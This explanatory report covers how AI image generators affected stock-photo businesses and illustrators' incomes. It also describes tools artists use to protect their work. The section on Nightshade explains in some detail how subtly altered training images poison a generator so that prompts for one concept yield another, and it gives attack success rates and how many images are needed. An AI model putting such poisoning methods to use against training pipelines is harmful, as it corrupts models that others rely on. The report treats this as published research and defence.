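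Shutterstock's 2025 results look similar. Shutterstock (2026) reported a 6 percent rise in revenue, which it credited to double-digit growth in its data, distribution and services business. That business includes custom photography and video for advertisers as well as AI training data, so some of the growth may have come from the custom work.

This income varies widely from quarter to quarter. In the second quarter of 2026, Getty's revenue from outside creative and editorial pictures dropped from $15.7 million to $5.2 million, a larger drop than the fall in its total revenue. In its results for the first quarter of 2026, Shutterstock also blamed the timing of data licensing deals, along with a slow start in its ordinary picture business. A developer that has trained on a library doesn't need to buy the same pictures again the next quarter, so the libraries have to keep finding new buyers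 or new pictures to sell.

The number of customers lost to AI generators is harder to measure, but Getty's revenue allows a rough comparison, since generators can replace many creative pictures but few editorial ones. In 2025, creative revenue rose 0.7 percent and editorial revenue rose 6.9 percent. Getty Images reported that in the second quarter of 2026, creative revenue fell 2.6 percent while editorial revenue rose 9.2 percent.

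The gap is in the direction one would expect if AI were taking customers, but 2026 was also a busy year for sport, which helps editorial sales. The creative figure also combines different businesses. Getty reported that large corporate customers were holding up and that the weakness was in iStock, its cheaper brand, and among advertising agencies.

According to StockStory's *The Top 5 Analyst Questions From Getty Images’s Q2 Earnings Call* (2026), Peters also said AI was increasingly hurting the company's business with customers who arrive through search. People looking for a cheap picture used to type a description into a search engine and end up at iStock. If they now get an answer or a picture from an AI product first, iStock loses the visit, even when they would have preferred a photograph.

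### The failed merger

In January 2025 Getty and Shutterstock agreed to merge in a deal worth about $3.7 billion. They expected to save $150 million to $200 million, presumably a year, within three years. The merged company would have had over a billion pictures and videos, based on Getty's present library and the roughly 450 million Shutterstock images that Dina (2026) reports in *Getty scraps $3.7bn Shutterstock merger over UK conditions*. AI developers looking for licensed training data would have had one fewer competing seller to buy from.

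US regulators cleared the merger in February 2026 without conditions. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority thought it would do no serious harm to competition in creative pictures, but worried about its effect on British news outlets that buy editorial pictures. In May it required Shutterstock to sell its editorial business, including two celebrity photo agencies. Getty's board voted unanimously against going ahead on those terms and ended the agreement on 7 July.

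AI may have been one reason the two struggling rivals tried to merge, but the merger failed because the regulator objected over celebrity and news photographs, the part of the business that AI image generators threaten least.

### Why Getty went bankrupt

After Getty called off the merger, Shutterstock's shares fell 30 percent to $9.81 in after-hours trading on 30 June, according to Ray (2026), in *Getty Images Pulls Plug on $3.7 Billion Shutterstock Merger*. Eight days earlier, Getty's shares had risen by as much as 145 percent in a day on news of its OpenAI deal, according to eWeek's *Getty Images Scores OpenAI Deal, Bringing Display Licensed Photos to ChatGPT* (2026). Getty's shares had been trading as a penny stock for much of the year.

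The rise did not last. In mid-August StockStory valued Getty's shares at $129.5 million, and by the end of September they were worth about $59 million, according to Equibles' *GETY · Getty Images Holdings, Inc. · Documents*. On 21 October Getty filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US process that lets a company keep operating while it rearranges its debts. Under the plan, the Getty family and the investment firm Koch Equity Development put in up to $533 million and take over the company, and the existing shares become worthless.

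Getty gave the court three causes, as Schrader reports:

- Courts had awarded more than $200 million, including interest, to former holders of its warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price.
- The merger collapsed. Getty had spent about $60 million on it by the end of June.
- Its debts cost about $239 million a year, under an arrangement meant to last only until the merger closed.

Getty Images told the court that the problems at iStock and among advertising agencies "are manageable and would not alone have necessitated" the bankruptcy filing. Getty had a motive to say this, because it wants to keep its customers and lenders. *Getty Images Files For US Bankruptcy, Advances Restructuring Plan* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes Reuters, which mentioned growing competition from AI-generated pictures alongside heavy debt.

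The figures mostly support Getty. In the second quarter of 2026 it paid $110.9 million to two groups of warrant holders, more than thirty times the roughly $3.4 million fall in its creative revenue. Its cash interest payments rose by $62.9 million, and over half of that increase was interest on money borrowed for the merger. The business still earned $62.3 million before interest, tax and similar items, on the company's own adjusted measure.

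Debt also explains why the shares lost so much value when revenue had barely moved. If a business is worth $2.3 billion and owes $2.1 billion, roughly what Getty owed in June, its shares are worth $200 million. A 9 percent fall in the value of the business would then make them worthless.

AI may still have contributed by leading lenders to charge Getty more. In October 2025 Getty replaced bonds paying 9.75 percent with bonds paying 14 percent. Lenders would have asked for a higher rate if they expected image generators to reduce stock-photo sales, but also if they were worried only about the warrants and the debt. Getty's accounts don't distinguish between these explanations.

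Getty's bankruptcy isn't over. In November, a group of smaller shareholders asked the judge to refuse final approval for a $143 million loan that they say would give the Getty and Koch families control of the company, according to Law360's *Getty Investors Say Ch. 11 Loan Locks In Insider Takeover*. Getty has told contributors that their royalties will continue unchanged.

### Who was not at the table

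Getty banned AI pictures in 2022 and later made a deal with OpenAI, the maker of DALL-E. The deal is limited evidence that licensing settled the conflict, because Getty had never sued OpenAI. It sued Stability AI, and that dispute continues in two countries. The Getty company suing in California is among those in bankruptcy, so Getty's new owners will probably decide how long to keep paying for the case.

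None of the deals in the table included Midjourney or Stability AI, the developers that artists were suing. None required a developer to stop using pictures it had already scraped, so a developer can license one library's pictures and keep training on other people's.

The licensing deals also left out most of the artists who protested in 2022. Photographers with pictures at Getty or Shutterstock get some money, on terms the libraries negotiated. An illustrator who posts a portfolio on ArtStation and works on commission has no library to negotiate for them. Gould observes that the deals are at the top end of the market and mostly benefit large companies.

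In surveys by the Design and Artists Copyright Society (DACS), which collects copyright fees for visual artists in Britain, 96 percent of the visual artists surveyed had given no permission for AI training, and nearly two-thirds did not know whether developers had used their work. Artists who answer a copyright society's survey may care about the subject more than most artists, but only a very unusual sample would turn a small minority into 96 percent.

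### Could collective licensing fill the gap?

Gould suggests that societies such as DACS sell developers blanket licences, which are single contracts covering the work of all the artists a society represents. The developer pays one fee, and the society divides it among its members. Individual deals are impractical because no developer will negotiate with tens of thousands of painters one at a time, and few painters could afford a lawyer to negotiate with OpenAI.

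A licensing deal also depends on the developer needing a licence. If training is fair use in the United States, a developer there does not need one. In Britain, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith's ruling in the Getty case lets a developer train abroad and sell the model to British customers, unless the Court of Appeal decides otherwise. Gould reports that lobbying by artists, musicians and publishers helped turn the British government away from a policy that favoured developers. That preserves the need for a licence to train in Britain but does not affect training done elsewhere.

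Sharing out the money fairly is also difficult. To pay artists according to use, a collecting society has to know whose pictures a developer trained on, and most developers don't publish that. The EU now requires developers to disclose some information about how they train their models, but Britain has no comparable law. Without this information, a society would have to pay everyone equally or use another record, such as how often books and magazines reproduce an artist's work. Counting reproductions would favour established painters over the illustrators whose names people type into prompts.

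The payments would probably be small. If developers together paid a society £5 million a year and 50,000 artists shared it equally, each would get £100, less than 1 percent of the £12,500 that Gould gives as the median yearly income of visual artists in 2024. Developers would have to pay many times as much for artists to notice, and Getty's contracts suggest that even the owner of 662 million pictures and videos can't charge much for each one.

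Collective licensing would suit an artist with a large body of existing work who is willing to let developers use it for a fee. It would do much less for a concept artist who is losing commissions, because the fee pays only for pictures already made. Some artists don't want developers to train on their work at any price. A collecting society that licensed its members' work by default would require those artists to opt out, as DeviantArt did in November 2022.

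## What happened to artists' work and income

For most illustrators, income depended less on licensing deals than on whether clients would go on ordering pictures.

### What people expected

Plagiarism Today's *Does AI Replace Human Creators?* (2024) describes two rival forecasts, one that generators would make creative workers more productive and the other that companies would use them to replace those workers. Jason Allen's "Art is dead, dude" was an extreme version of the second. Adobe and pixiv took the first view when they accepted AI pictures. Hertzmann's view was between the two, since he expected art to survive but some commercial artists to lose their livelihoods.

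Cheung's *Is the panic over AI art overblown?* describes a Chinese freelancer, under the pseudonym Zhang Wei, whom a company hired in October 2022 to draw 65 characters for novels at 120 yuan ($17.70) each. The company liked his first draft and paid him for it, but days later replaced him with an image generator that cost 2 cents a picture. He would have earned about $1,150 for the full job, while the generator's 65 pictures cost $1.30.

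In a survey at the end of 2023 by DACS, the British copyright society, 77 percent of respondents agreed that AI would replace jobs and opportunities, and some artists expected this within two or three years, according to DJS Research's *Almost nine in ten artists* (2024). Economists were more cautious about timing. Oren Reshef, who worked on one of the first studies of freelancers, told WashU Olin's *Study* (2023) that AI "could be very different in 10 years", so his team measured the very short run.

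### Cheaper drawings, more orders

The most hopeful figures come from China. NovelAI launched its generator for anime pictures on 3 October 2022. Three days later hackers leaked the model, and anyone could then run it for free. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, treated the leak as a natural experiment, an accident that affects one group and spares a similar one. They collected 197,068 orders placed between January 2022 and February 2023 on Mihuashi, China's leading site for commissioning art. They compared full-body character drawings, which the leaked model could make, with wallpapers, which they thought it probably couldn't:

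effect = (drawings after − drawings before) − (wallpapers after − wallpapers before)

Subtracting the change in wallpapers removes the effect of anything that affected both categories equally, such as students returning to university. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and most of the studies below use it.

Zhang and colleagues report that the average price fell by 64 percent, orders rose by 121 percent and revenue rose by 56 percent. These figures can't all be right, because revenue is price times orders, and those changes in price and orders would cut revenue by 20 percent (0.36 × 2.21 = 0.80). The estimates are in logarithms (−0.643, 1.21 and 0.567), and Zhang and colleagues treat them as percentages, which only works for small changes. The correct conversion gives a 47 percent fall in price, a 235 percent rise in orders and a 76 percent rise in revenue, which are consistent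 (0.526 × 3.35 = 1.76).

The market therefore grew even more than the paper claims. But an illustrator who kept drawing by hand at the same speed earned about 47 percent less per hour at the new average price. Prices fell mostly on orders for personal use, such as a picture of someone's own character. Prices for commercial orders, which let the buyer use the picture in business, fell by only about 9 percent.

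Zhang and colleagues also found that artists who had registered before the leak completed 97 percent of the orders after it, and they advised artists to embrace generators. The finding supports that advice less than it seems to, because newcomers had less than five months to build a reputation before the data ended, and the registered artists include any who had started using the leaked model.

Because the study compares only two categories, anything else that happened to character drawings that winter would be counted as an effect of AI. With so few groups, its standard errors are practically zero, so the reported statistical significance means little. The prices are the bottom of the range each customer offered. Only about a third of orders were completed, but those show the same pattern.

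### Uploads and attention on pixiv

Pixiv started labelling AI pictures in October 2022, which let researchers count them. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) used every post from April 2021 to March 2023, about 10.5 million. They studied the same NovelAI launch, but compared illustrators with comic artists. Comics need characters to look the same in every panel, which the generator did badly. In November 2022, AI accounted for about 22 percent of new illustrations and 4 percent of new comics.

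After the launch, illustrators already on the site uploaded 10.1 percent fewer pictures than if they had followed the comic artists' trend. The drop was 14.3 percent for those who linked to places where they sold work or subscriptions. The most prolific 1 percent cut back disproportionately. Illustrations also received fewer bookmarks, which viewers use to save pictures they like. Artists on pixiv turn that attention into paid subscriptions and requests, so fewer bookmarks probably mean less money later.

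Illustrators who mostly drew characters from a franchise that AI users had flooded reduced their uploads more than others. This suggests that fear of having their work used for training was not the only reason, since that fear should not depend on the franchise. The illustrators most exposed to AI pictures also began drawing from a wider range of franchises and avoiding subjects that AI users favoured.

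Fewer than 0.5 percent of the established artists switched to posting mainly AI pictures. Illustrators who joined after the launch made about 90 percent of the AI pictures. Newcomers who used AI posted about 15 works a month, compared with 1.6 for an established illustrator. Some established artists may have used AI for sketches, which the labels don't show.

The estimate of 10.1 percent could be too small because comic artists faced some AI competition too, or too large if viewers who were tired of AI illustrations moved to comics. It also measures uploads rather than sales, and an artist who posts less on pixiv may be earning the same elsewhere.

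*Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (Wei and Tyson, 2024) covers 15.2 million pixiv posts from January 2022 to January 2024. New works per week rose by over 50 percent between October 2022 and May 2023, but views and comments did not rise to match. If total views stay level while uploads rise by half, the average work gets a third fewer views. The number of new artists posting their own work fell by 4.3 percent between the first months of 2022 and the same months of 2023.

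Wei found that long-standing members were as active as before, but this may not contradict Kim and colleagues. Wei counts active accounts before and after, without a comparison group, while Kim and colleagues follow individual artists and compare them with others on the same site. Wei's count could stay steady even if image generators reduced activity, because the site might otherwise have grown.

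Evidence from the portfolio sites is much thinner. In *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice*, Porres and Gomez-Villa (2024) sampled 250 artists with more than 2,000 followers on ArtStation and DeviantArt. Between January 2021 and October 2023, uploads fell on ArtStation and rose on DeviantArt. When they split the artists by experience, those who had posted before January 2022 were uploading less and those who started later were uploading more.

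This split would show much the same pattern if image generators had never existed. In any fixed group of artists, some lose interest or change jobs, so the group's uploads fall, while uploads from a group defined by having started later can only rise from zero. Porres and Gomez-Villa admit that they haven't controlled for other causes, and they suspect that the earlier boom in NFTs (digital tokens that people traded as art) had already driven some artists away.

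### Freelance jobs and payrolls

In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) studied Upwork, one of the largest general marketplaces where businesses hire designers and other freelancers. Freelancers in the occupations most exposed to AI, including image work, got 2 percent fewer contracts and earned 5 percent less after the AI releases of 2022, according to Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*. The average contract therefore paid about 3 percent less. Experienced freelancers who charged more for better work lost the most.

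For image work, VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence and its short-term effects on employment* starts its "after" period in April 2022, when DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out. But in April OpenAI had given only 200 people access to DALL-E 2, and Midjourney didn't open to the public until July. Hardly any clients could have used a generator in several of the months counted as "after", so the measured effect is probably too small.

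*The Impact of Generative AI on Online Freelancing Platforms* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) used 1.4 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023. Posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17 percent after the image generators arrived. This fall is larger than the Upwork figures partly because it covers only image work, while the Upwork figures include other exposed occupations. A job post is also only an invitation to bid, and a client can post fewer while rehiring a designer they already know.

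The published version, *Who Is AI Replacing?*, adds that although fewer people posted writing and coding jobs, the remaining jobs were more complex and paid better. If the same happened with images, the average fee would rise while fewer people earned it.

Employees are harder to study, and the evidence of harm is weakest for them. In the Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, Christos Makridis reports on his comparison of American artistic occupations that were more and less exposed to AI. He found no clear drop in earnings in the first years, uncertain effects on employment, and a clearer change in working hours. However, his measure of exposure is based on how much a *language* model could help with an occupation's tasks, so it may class illustrators as safer than copywriters even when image generators threaten illustrators more.

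### A stock library that let AI in

The most detailed study of sales is *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025). It covers a large stock-image library that began accepting labelled AI pictures in December 2022. Goldberg and Lam don't name the library, but the date and rules match Adobe Stock's. The library still banned AI pictures that showed real brands or were intended for news, so they could compare searches such as "tennis ball" with searches such as "Starbucks". The data covered 1,841 search terms, 62,124 artists and nearly 3.3 million pictures. Every picture costs a subscriber the same, and the artist receives 33 percent of that price, so the number of sales is a fair guide to income.

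Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gave newer estimates than the 2025 paper:

| Change after the library accepted AI pictures | 2025 paper | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures each month | +78% | +136% |
| Artists active each month | +88% | +47% |
| Active artists not using AI | −23% | −29% |
| Total sales | +39% | +82% |
| Sales of pictures made without AI | fell substantially | −28% |

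The estimates shifted considerably in a year, so the size of each effect is uncertain, but none changed direction. If the library sold 100 pictures a month before the change, it would have sold 182 afterwards according to the newer estimates, 72 made without AI and 110 made with it. Of the AI pictures, 28 replaced human-made ones and 82 were extra sales.

AI images almost completely replaced pictures made without AI in some small, specialised subjects. Pictures of people were replaced less, perhaps because the library requires a signed release from anyone whose likeness appears. The average quality of the pictures made without AI rose slightly, which suggests that the contributors who left were weaker.

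Some of those who "left" may only have switched to generators. Others may have shifted toward brand and news pictures, where AI was still banned, which would increase human work in the comparison group and make the losses look larger than they were. Goldberg and Lam also infer sales from whether a picture has ever sold. They can't observe customers who stopped visiting because they could generate pictures themselves, which Getty's chief executive later said was happening at his company.

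### What artists report

The data in these studies mostly end in 2023 or early 2024, so they measure the effect of image models that are now several generations old. Most of the evidence for 2025 and 2026 comes from asking artists.

*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 artists between October 2025 and January 2026. The researchers recruited 343 of them online and checked their portfolios or similar evidence. The other 35 came from a professional convention or through artists the team trusted. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) describes a survey in Britain answered by about 600 of the Association of Photographers' roughly 3,000 members. Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reports on a poll of about 300 illustrators, designers and other visual creators in Japan, which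 the newspaper Nikkei and the Freelance Association ran in March and April 2026. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* covers another Japanese poll, by the Freelance League of Japan.

| Survey | Reported loss | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 54% lower income | 61% disrupted work; 43% no clear effect on income |
| Association of Photographers | 58% lost work to AI | average income up 10% in a year |
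| Nikkei and Freelance Association | 22% lower income because of AI | 49% no change; 9% higher |
| Freelance League of Japan | about 12% lower income because of AI | 2.7% lost more than half |

The figures range from 12 to 58 percent partly because the questions differed. Someone can lose a job to AI and replace it with another, which counts as lost work but not as lower income. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, 90 percent thought AI had reduced their opportunities to earn, while 54 percent said it had reduced their income.

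How a survey recruits respondents matters at least as much. Suppose 2,000 out of 10,000 illustrators have lost income to AI, and 4 percent of them answer a survey about AI, compared with 1 percent of the rest. Each group will send 80 replies, so the survey results will show that half of illustrators have lost income, when the true share is a fifth.

Jiang and colleagues presented their survey as a study of AI's effects on the workplace and spread most of the invitations through the first author's network. They warn that people with strong negative views may be overrepresented. Checking portfolios keeps out impostors but doesn't correct for this. In their sample, 99 percent disliked generative AI and 85 percent never used it at work.

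Other samples look very different. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) is based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers. Of the 11 who worked in design and media, 10 used AI. One of them said a logo that used to take three to five days now took at most 15 minutes, and that many people were losing their jobs as a result. These designers compete for jobs online and would probably lose work if they refused the tools, while many of the artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed have clients who discourage AI.

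DACS sent its 2023 survey to its mailing list, posted it on social media, and received 1,000 replies. It has about 180,000 artist members, according to The Independent. About a third of respondents were using AI in their practice or for related tasks, according to DACS's *AI and artists*. DACS's *89% of UK artists want the Government to better protect their work* reports that 95 percent wanted developers to ask before training on their work, and that 84 percent would sign up to a scheme that paid them for it. DACS might run such a scheme itself, so the people on its mailing list are probably keener on it than other artists.

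Some surveys also serve a campaign. The Association of Illustrators' *AI and the Future of Illustration*, which invited illustrators to a survey in 2026, mentioned reduced fees and unauthorised use of their work, and said the association would use the answers to inform decision-makers. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* reported that an earlier report by the association and four other British creators' groups drew on over 10,000 people. MLex's *Generative AI leading to new kind of industrial collapse* reported that a third of illustrators had lost commissions to AI. That figure may well be right, but even a large survey can be biased if the people who reply differ from those who don't.

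Photographers who reported losing work put their losses at about £35,000 a year on average, up 142 percent from the previous survey, according to Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years*. Yet average income rose by 10 percent. This may be because photographers who left the trade also gave up their membership, so the survey didn't reach them. It's also possible that a few members with big clients lost large sums while others earned more.

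British artists' incomes were falling before AI image generators appeared. CREATe's *New Report* (2024) found that visual artists' median self-employed income fell by 47.5 percent in real terms between 2010 and 2023, to £12,500. The University of Glasgow centre surveyed 1,451 artists for DACS in 2024. Useful image generators existed for only the last year or so of the period, and the researchers put more weight on Brexit and the pandemic. Of the artists surveyed, 56.5 percent said Brexit had changed demand for their work, almost always for the worse. Artists whose income fell in 2025 may therefore blame AI for a decline that has several causes.

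### How a market can grow while its artists earn less

Separating total revenue from individual artists' income resolves most of the apparent conflict between these findings. If ten illustrators on a website equally share 100 orders a month at $100 each, the market is worth $10,000 a month and each illustrator earns $1,000.

Then a generator arrives, and people who would never have paid $100 start ordering cheap pictures. The site now handles 300 orders a month:

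- 60 customers still pay $100 for a hand-drawn picture, or $6,000 in total.
- 240 customers pay $37.50 for a picture made mostly with AI, or $9,000 in total.

Revenue is up 50 percent to $15,000 because orders have tripled while the average price has halved to $50. Zhang and colleagues found roughly the same changes. How the ten illustrators fare depends on who fills the cheap orders.

If newcomers fill them, as on pixiv, the ten illustrators share $6,000, or $600 each. That is 40 percent less than before, even though the market grew by half.

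If two of the ten switch to the generator and fill all the cheap orders, those two earn $4,500 each. The other eight share the $6,000 and earn $750 each. One researcher would correctly find that established artists did all the work and earned 50 percent more as a group, and another who surveyed the ten would correctly find that 80 percent had lost income.

The example assumes that buyers who want hand-drawn pictures keep paying the same price. Commercial clients on Mihuashi mostly did in the first five months. On Upwork, established freelancers with higher prices lost more than others, so clients there may have become less willing to pay extra for experience.

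### Which forecasts held

Commercial illustration has survived four years of image generators, despite the forecast that they would end it. In the Nikkei poll, 49 percent of creators reported no change in income from AI and 9 percent reported an increase. Most of the artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed still made their living mainly from art. Some clients wanted human work more than before, and one illustrator said the spread of AI pictures had brought her more customers.

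The description of image generators as "just another tool" fit the pictures, but it was mostly wrong about what happened to artists. Zhou and Lee (2024) found in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* that artists who adopted text-to-image AI became more productive, although the average novelty of their work fell. But on pixiv and in the stock library, much of the gain went to newcomers. Established artists competed with the tool without using it, and advice to adopt it was little help to those whose clients would drop them for doing so.

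The evidence best fits a narrower forecast, that generators would take cheap and generic work first. Among Japanese creators who had lost income, the most common explanation was that companies had replaced orders with AI, and one illustrator gave generic icons and simple designs as examples. On Mihuashi, the price collapse was in personal orders. The exceptions were prolific illustrators on pixiv and experienced freelancers on Upwork, who were among the hardest hit, so skill did not reliably protect artists.

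These effects came quickly in online markets. AI made up over a fifth of new illustrations on pixiv within about a month of NovelAI's launch, and posts for image jobs on the freelance marketplace had dropped by mid-2023. In September 2022, Greg Rutkowski had worried about how visible his work would be in a year, and human illustrators on pixiv were losing viewers' attention within six months. Income losses took longer to become common. In 2023, some artists told DACS that AI would replace jobs within two or three years. If the surveys of 2025 and 2026 are even roughly accurate, they were right about a sizeable minority of their profession. In the Nikkei poll, 49 percent expected their income to fall further within the next three years.

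## How artists protected their work and policed AI use, 2023 to 2026

Artists began protecting their work without waiting for courts or collecting societies to act. From 2023, many altered their pictures before posting them, so that a model trained on the pictures would learn something false. The communities where they posted wrote rules about AI, and members began checking one another's work for AI use.

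### Glaze and style

An email from an artist named Van Deun led to the first of these tools. She had found Fawkes, University of Chicago software that alters photographs to confuse facial recognition. According to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*, she asked its makers whether it could protect her art too. Ben Zhao's laboratory at the university then worked with professional artists, including Karla Ortiz, who was suing Stability AI.

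By then people were copying individual artists' styles by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of pictures. About 20 pictures by one artist and 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card were enough. Fine-tuning works even for illustrators whose names appear too rarely in the training captions for a prompt to reproduce their style. One Reddit user fine-tuned a model on the work of the American illustrator Hollie Mengert and gave it away.

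Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, describe a defence that adds a "cloak" to a picture, a change so slight that most people overlook it. The software works in three steps:

1. It picks a target style from a list of 1,119, one different enough from the artist's own that a mix of the two would look wrong.
2. It repaints the picture in that style, for example as a Van Gogh oil, and keeps the subject and layout.
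3. It searches for a small change to the original that makes an image generator process it almost as if it were the repainted version.

In symbols, the third step looks for the cloak δ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

Here x is the original picture, T is the target style and Ω(x, T) is the picture repainted in that style. Φ is the program that compresses a picture into the numbers a generator trains on. LPIPS estimates how visible the change is to a person, p is the limit on visibility, and α sets the penalty for exceeding it. The first term moves the cloaked picture closer to the repainted one, and the second keeps the cloak hard to see.

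Fawkes did not work on art because it spread its changes over everything in the picture, including objects and their positions. The repainted copy differs from the original mainly in style, so Glaze concentrates its small changes almost entirely on style.

A model fine-tuned on cloaked watercolours therefore learns to associate the artist's name with a style closer to Van Gogh's. When someone asks it for a new picture in her style, it produces oil brushstrokes or an awkward blend of the two styles.

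The Chicago team trained imitation models on work by four living artists and 195 historical painters, then asked artists to judge the results. More than 93 percent of the judges thought the imitation had failed when Stable Diffusion was trained on cloaked pictures, compared with fewer than 5 percent when it was trained on unprotected ones. The failure rating was 87 percent for artists who had cloaked only a quarter of their online work, and above 85 percent against the countermeasures the team tried. More than 92 percent of the 1,156 artists surveyed thought the changes made by cloaking were too small to harm the value of their art.

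The toolmakers ran these tests themselves and recruited the judges through artists' networks, where most people probably wanted Glaze to work. But the same judges called the unprotected imitations good, and an automatic classifier agreed with them about the cloaked ones. The figure for countermeasures is the least reliable, since the team could only try methods it had thought of.

### Nightshade and words

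Glaze protects one artist against one kind of imitator. The same laboratory's second tool, Nightshade, was meant to damage the large models that companies train on scraped pictures. The *Nightshade* paper (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that a model may train on hundreds of millions of pictures, but few of them show any one thing. In a 600-million-picture portion of LAION-5B, only about one caption in 2,000 mentioned a dragon.

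A simple way to exploit this is to post pictures of cats with the caption "dog". The team needed 500 to 1,000 of these to spoil a concept, and a developer can easily filter them out because the captions don't match the pictures. Nightshade instead starts with a real picture of a dog and a truthful caption, then alters the picture slightly so that a person still sees a dog but the generator processes something close to a cat. After training on enough of these pictures, the generator produces a cat when a user types "dog".

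The attack succeeded 70 to 80 percent of the time with 50 poisoned pictures and more than 84 percent of the time with 200. Using a related word in the prompt did not avoid the attack, because poisoning "dog" also spoiled pictures of "puppy" and "husky". Poisoning "fantasy art" spoiled pictures in the style of Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy painter, even without naming him in the poisoned captions. Poisoning 250 different concepts with 100 pictures each also badly degraded the model's pictures of everything else.

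The headline figure of 100 pictures depends on the size of the training run. In most of the tests, the team updated a finished model with only 100,000 new pictures, so 100 poisoned ones made up one in a thousand. The team also found that an attack needs poisoned pictures equal to about 2 percent of the clean pictures related to the concept. If that ratio holds at full scale, spoiling "dragon" in a model trained from scratch on the 600 million pictures would take about 12,500 poisoned dragons. One illustrator could not draw that many, but a large community might already have them.

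Shan and colleagues proposed Nightshade to deter developers from ignoring opt-out lists and notices such as the NoAI tag. If scraped pictures might be poisoned, a developer has to pay to check them, which makes licensed pictures relatively cheaper. They did not expect artists to destroy commercial models with it.

### How researchers defeated the cloaks

Other researchers soon looked for ways to remove the protection, and one group published a method in 2023. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports several limitations that the Chicago laboratory found when it tested that group's code.

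In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested the popular protection tools and found that ordinary, easily available image processing was enough to make imitation work again. People who compared the results agreed. The team concluded that such tools give artists "a false sense of security" and urged researchers to develop other kinds of protection. The team included Nicholas Carlini, whose work on near-copies the artists cite in their lawsuit against Stability AI.

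In June 2025 another group presented LightShed, which detects protected pictures and strips out the protection. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025), LightShed recognised Nightshade pictures with 99.98 percent accuracy, and people had by then downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times in total. The LightShed researchers said they wanted to prompt better defences and hoped to work with the makers of the existing ones. Their summary, TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025), uses nearly the same phrase as Hönig and colleagues, "a false sense of protection".

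The University of Chicago, which developed Glaze, tells users that the tool is "not a permanent solution" and hopes it will help artists until laws and regulations catch up. An artist who posted a cloaked picture in 2023 can't improve the cloak on copies that others have already downloaded, and a developer can keep those copies until someone invents a way to remove the cloak.

A tool that detects cloaked pictures might still give artists some of what they wanted. A developer could use it to leave those pictures out of its training data. If the developer removed the cloaking instead, artists could use that in court as evidence that it knew they objected, much as they hoped to use the NoAI tag. Neither outcome protects a picture from an anonymous hobbyist with a home computer, the imitator Glaze was designed to stop.

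### Rules on Reddit

Cloaks concern what models learn from artists, but art communities also had to decide what to do with the images models produced. The best count of their decisions comes from Reddit, because each community there writes and publishes its own rules.

Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2025), in *AI Rules?*, collected the rules of more than 300,000 Reddit communities in July 2023 and again in November 2024. They used a language model to find the rules about AI, after checking its answers against their own until the two almost always agreed. Among the 227,737 English-language communities present both times, the number with an AI rule rose from 1,348 to 2,808. That is only 1.2 percent, but many communities are tiny and have no rules at all. Among the largest 1 percent, the share with an AI rule rose from 8.4 to 17.1 percent.

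Art communities made up 13 percent of the communities with AI rules and about 2 percent of those that had only other rules. Celebrity communities were also heavily overrepresented, but for a different reason, since most of their AI rules were about faked photographs. Support groups, where people mostly talk, rarely had AI rules.

Of the 4,458 AI rules the team found in the second collection, 55 percent banned AI content outright, 24 percent banned it with exceptions, and 18 percent required people to disclose it. Some rules did more than one of these. About 1 percent, in communities devoted to AI, required it.

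Moderators described AI content as low quality in about 13 percent of the rules, as inauthentic in 12 percent and as low effort in 11 percent. They mentioned ethics in only 3 percent, which is surprising because the artists who protested on ArtStation had talked mostly about theft. At least 40 percent of the rules included no reason. Moderators may hold strong views that they leave out of a one-line rule, but the reasons they did write down were mainly about the quality and authenticity of posts.

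A community's rule on AI is also poor evidence of how strongly its members feel. Lloyd and colleagues suspect that communities write rules after a quarrel, so a group whose members all dislike AI may never need one. An increase in rules could therefore reflect either more quarrels or more opposition.

### Suspicion

The quarrels seem out of proportion to the number of AI pictures people noticed. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (Matatov, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2024) covered 57 art communities on Reddit, 24 of which banned AI. In 2022 and 2023, posters declared AI use, or commenters alleged it, in about 0.5 percent of posts with pictures. The true share was probably higher, because this figure excludes AI pictures that nobody declared or questioned.

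Posts declared as AI-made peaked in August 2022 and then declined, partly because enthusiasts had other places to go. Accusations of AI use began to rise at about that time and stayed high for longer. They also grew more hostile, especially in communities without an AI rule, perhaps because members who can't report a picture to a moderator can object only in the comments.

Bans on AI images did discourage people who posted AI work openly. In communities with a ban, 8.6 percent of newcomers who declared their first picture as AI posted again after a month, compared with 23.5 percent of newcomers in general. In communities without a ban, the two groups were almost equally likely to return. The figures for AI users cover only people who declared their use of AI.

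*But Can You Draw It Live?* (Shen, Carrera and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which people rated a picture lower when they believed AI had made it. In one, participants could not tell which pictures were AI-made and generally preferred the AI ones, but they gave lower ratings to the pictures they believed were AI-made. Disclosure rules therefore require people to attach a label that makes viewers like their work less, and the easiest way to avoid that is not to disclose.

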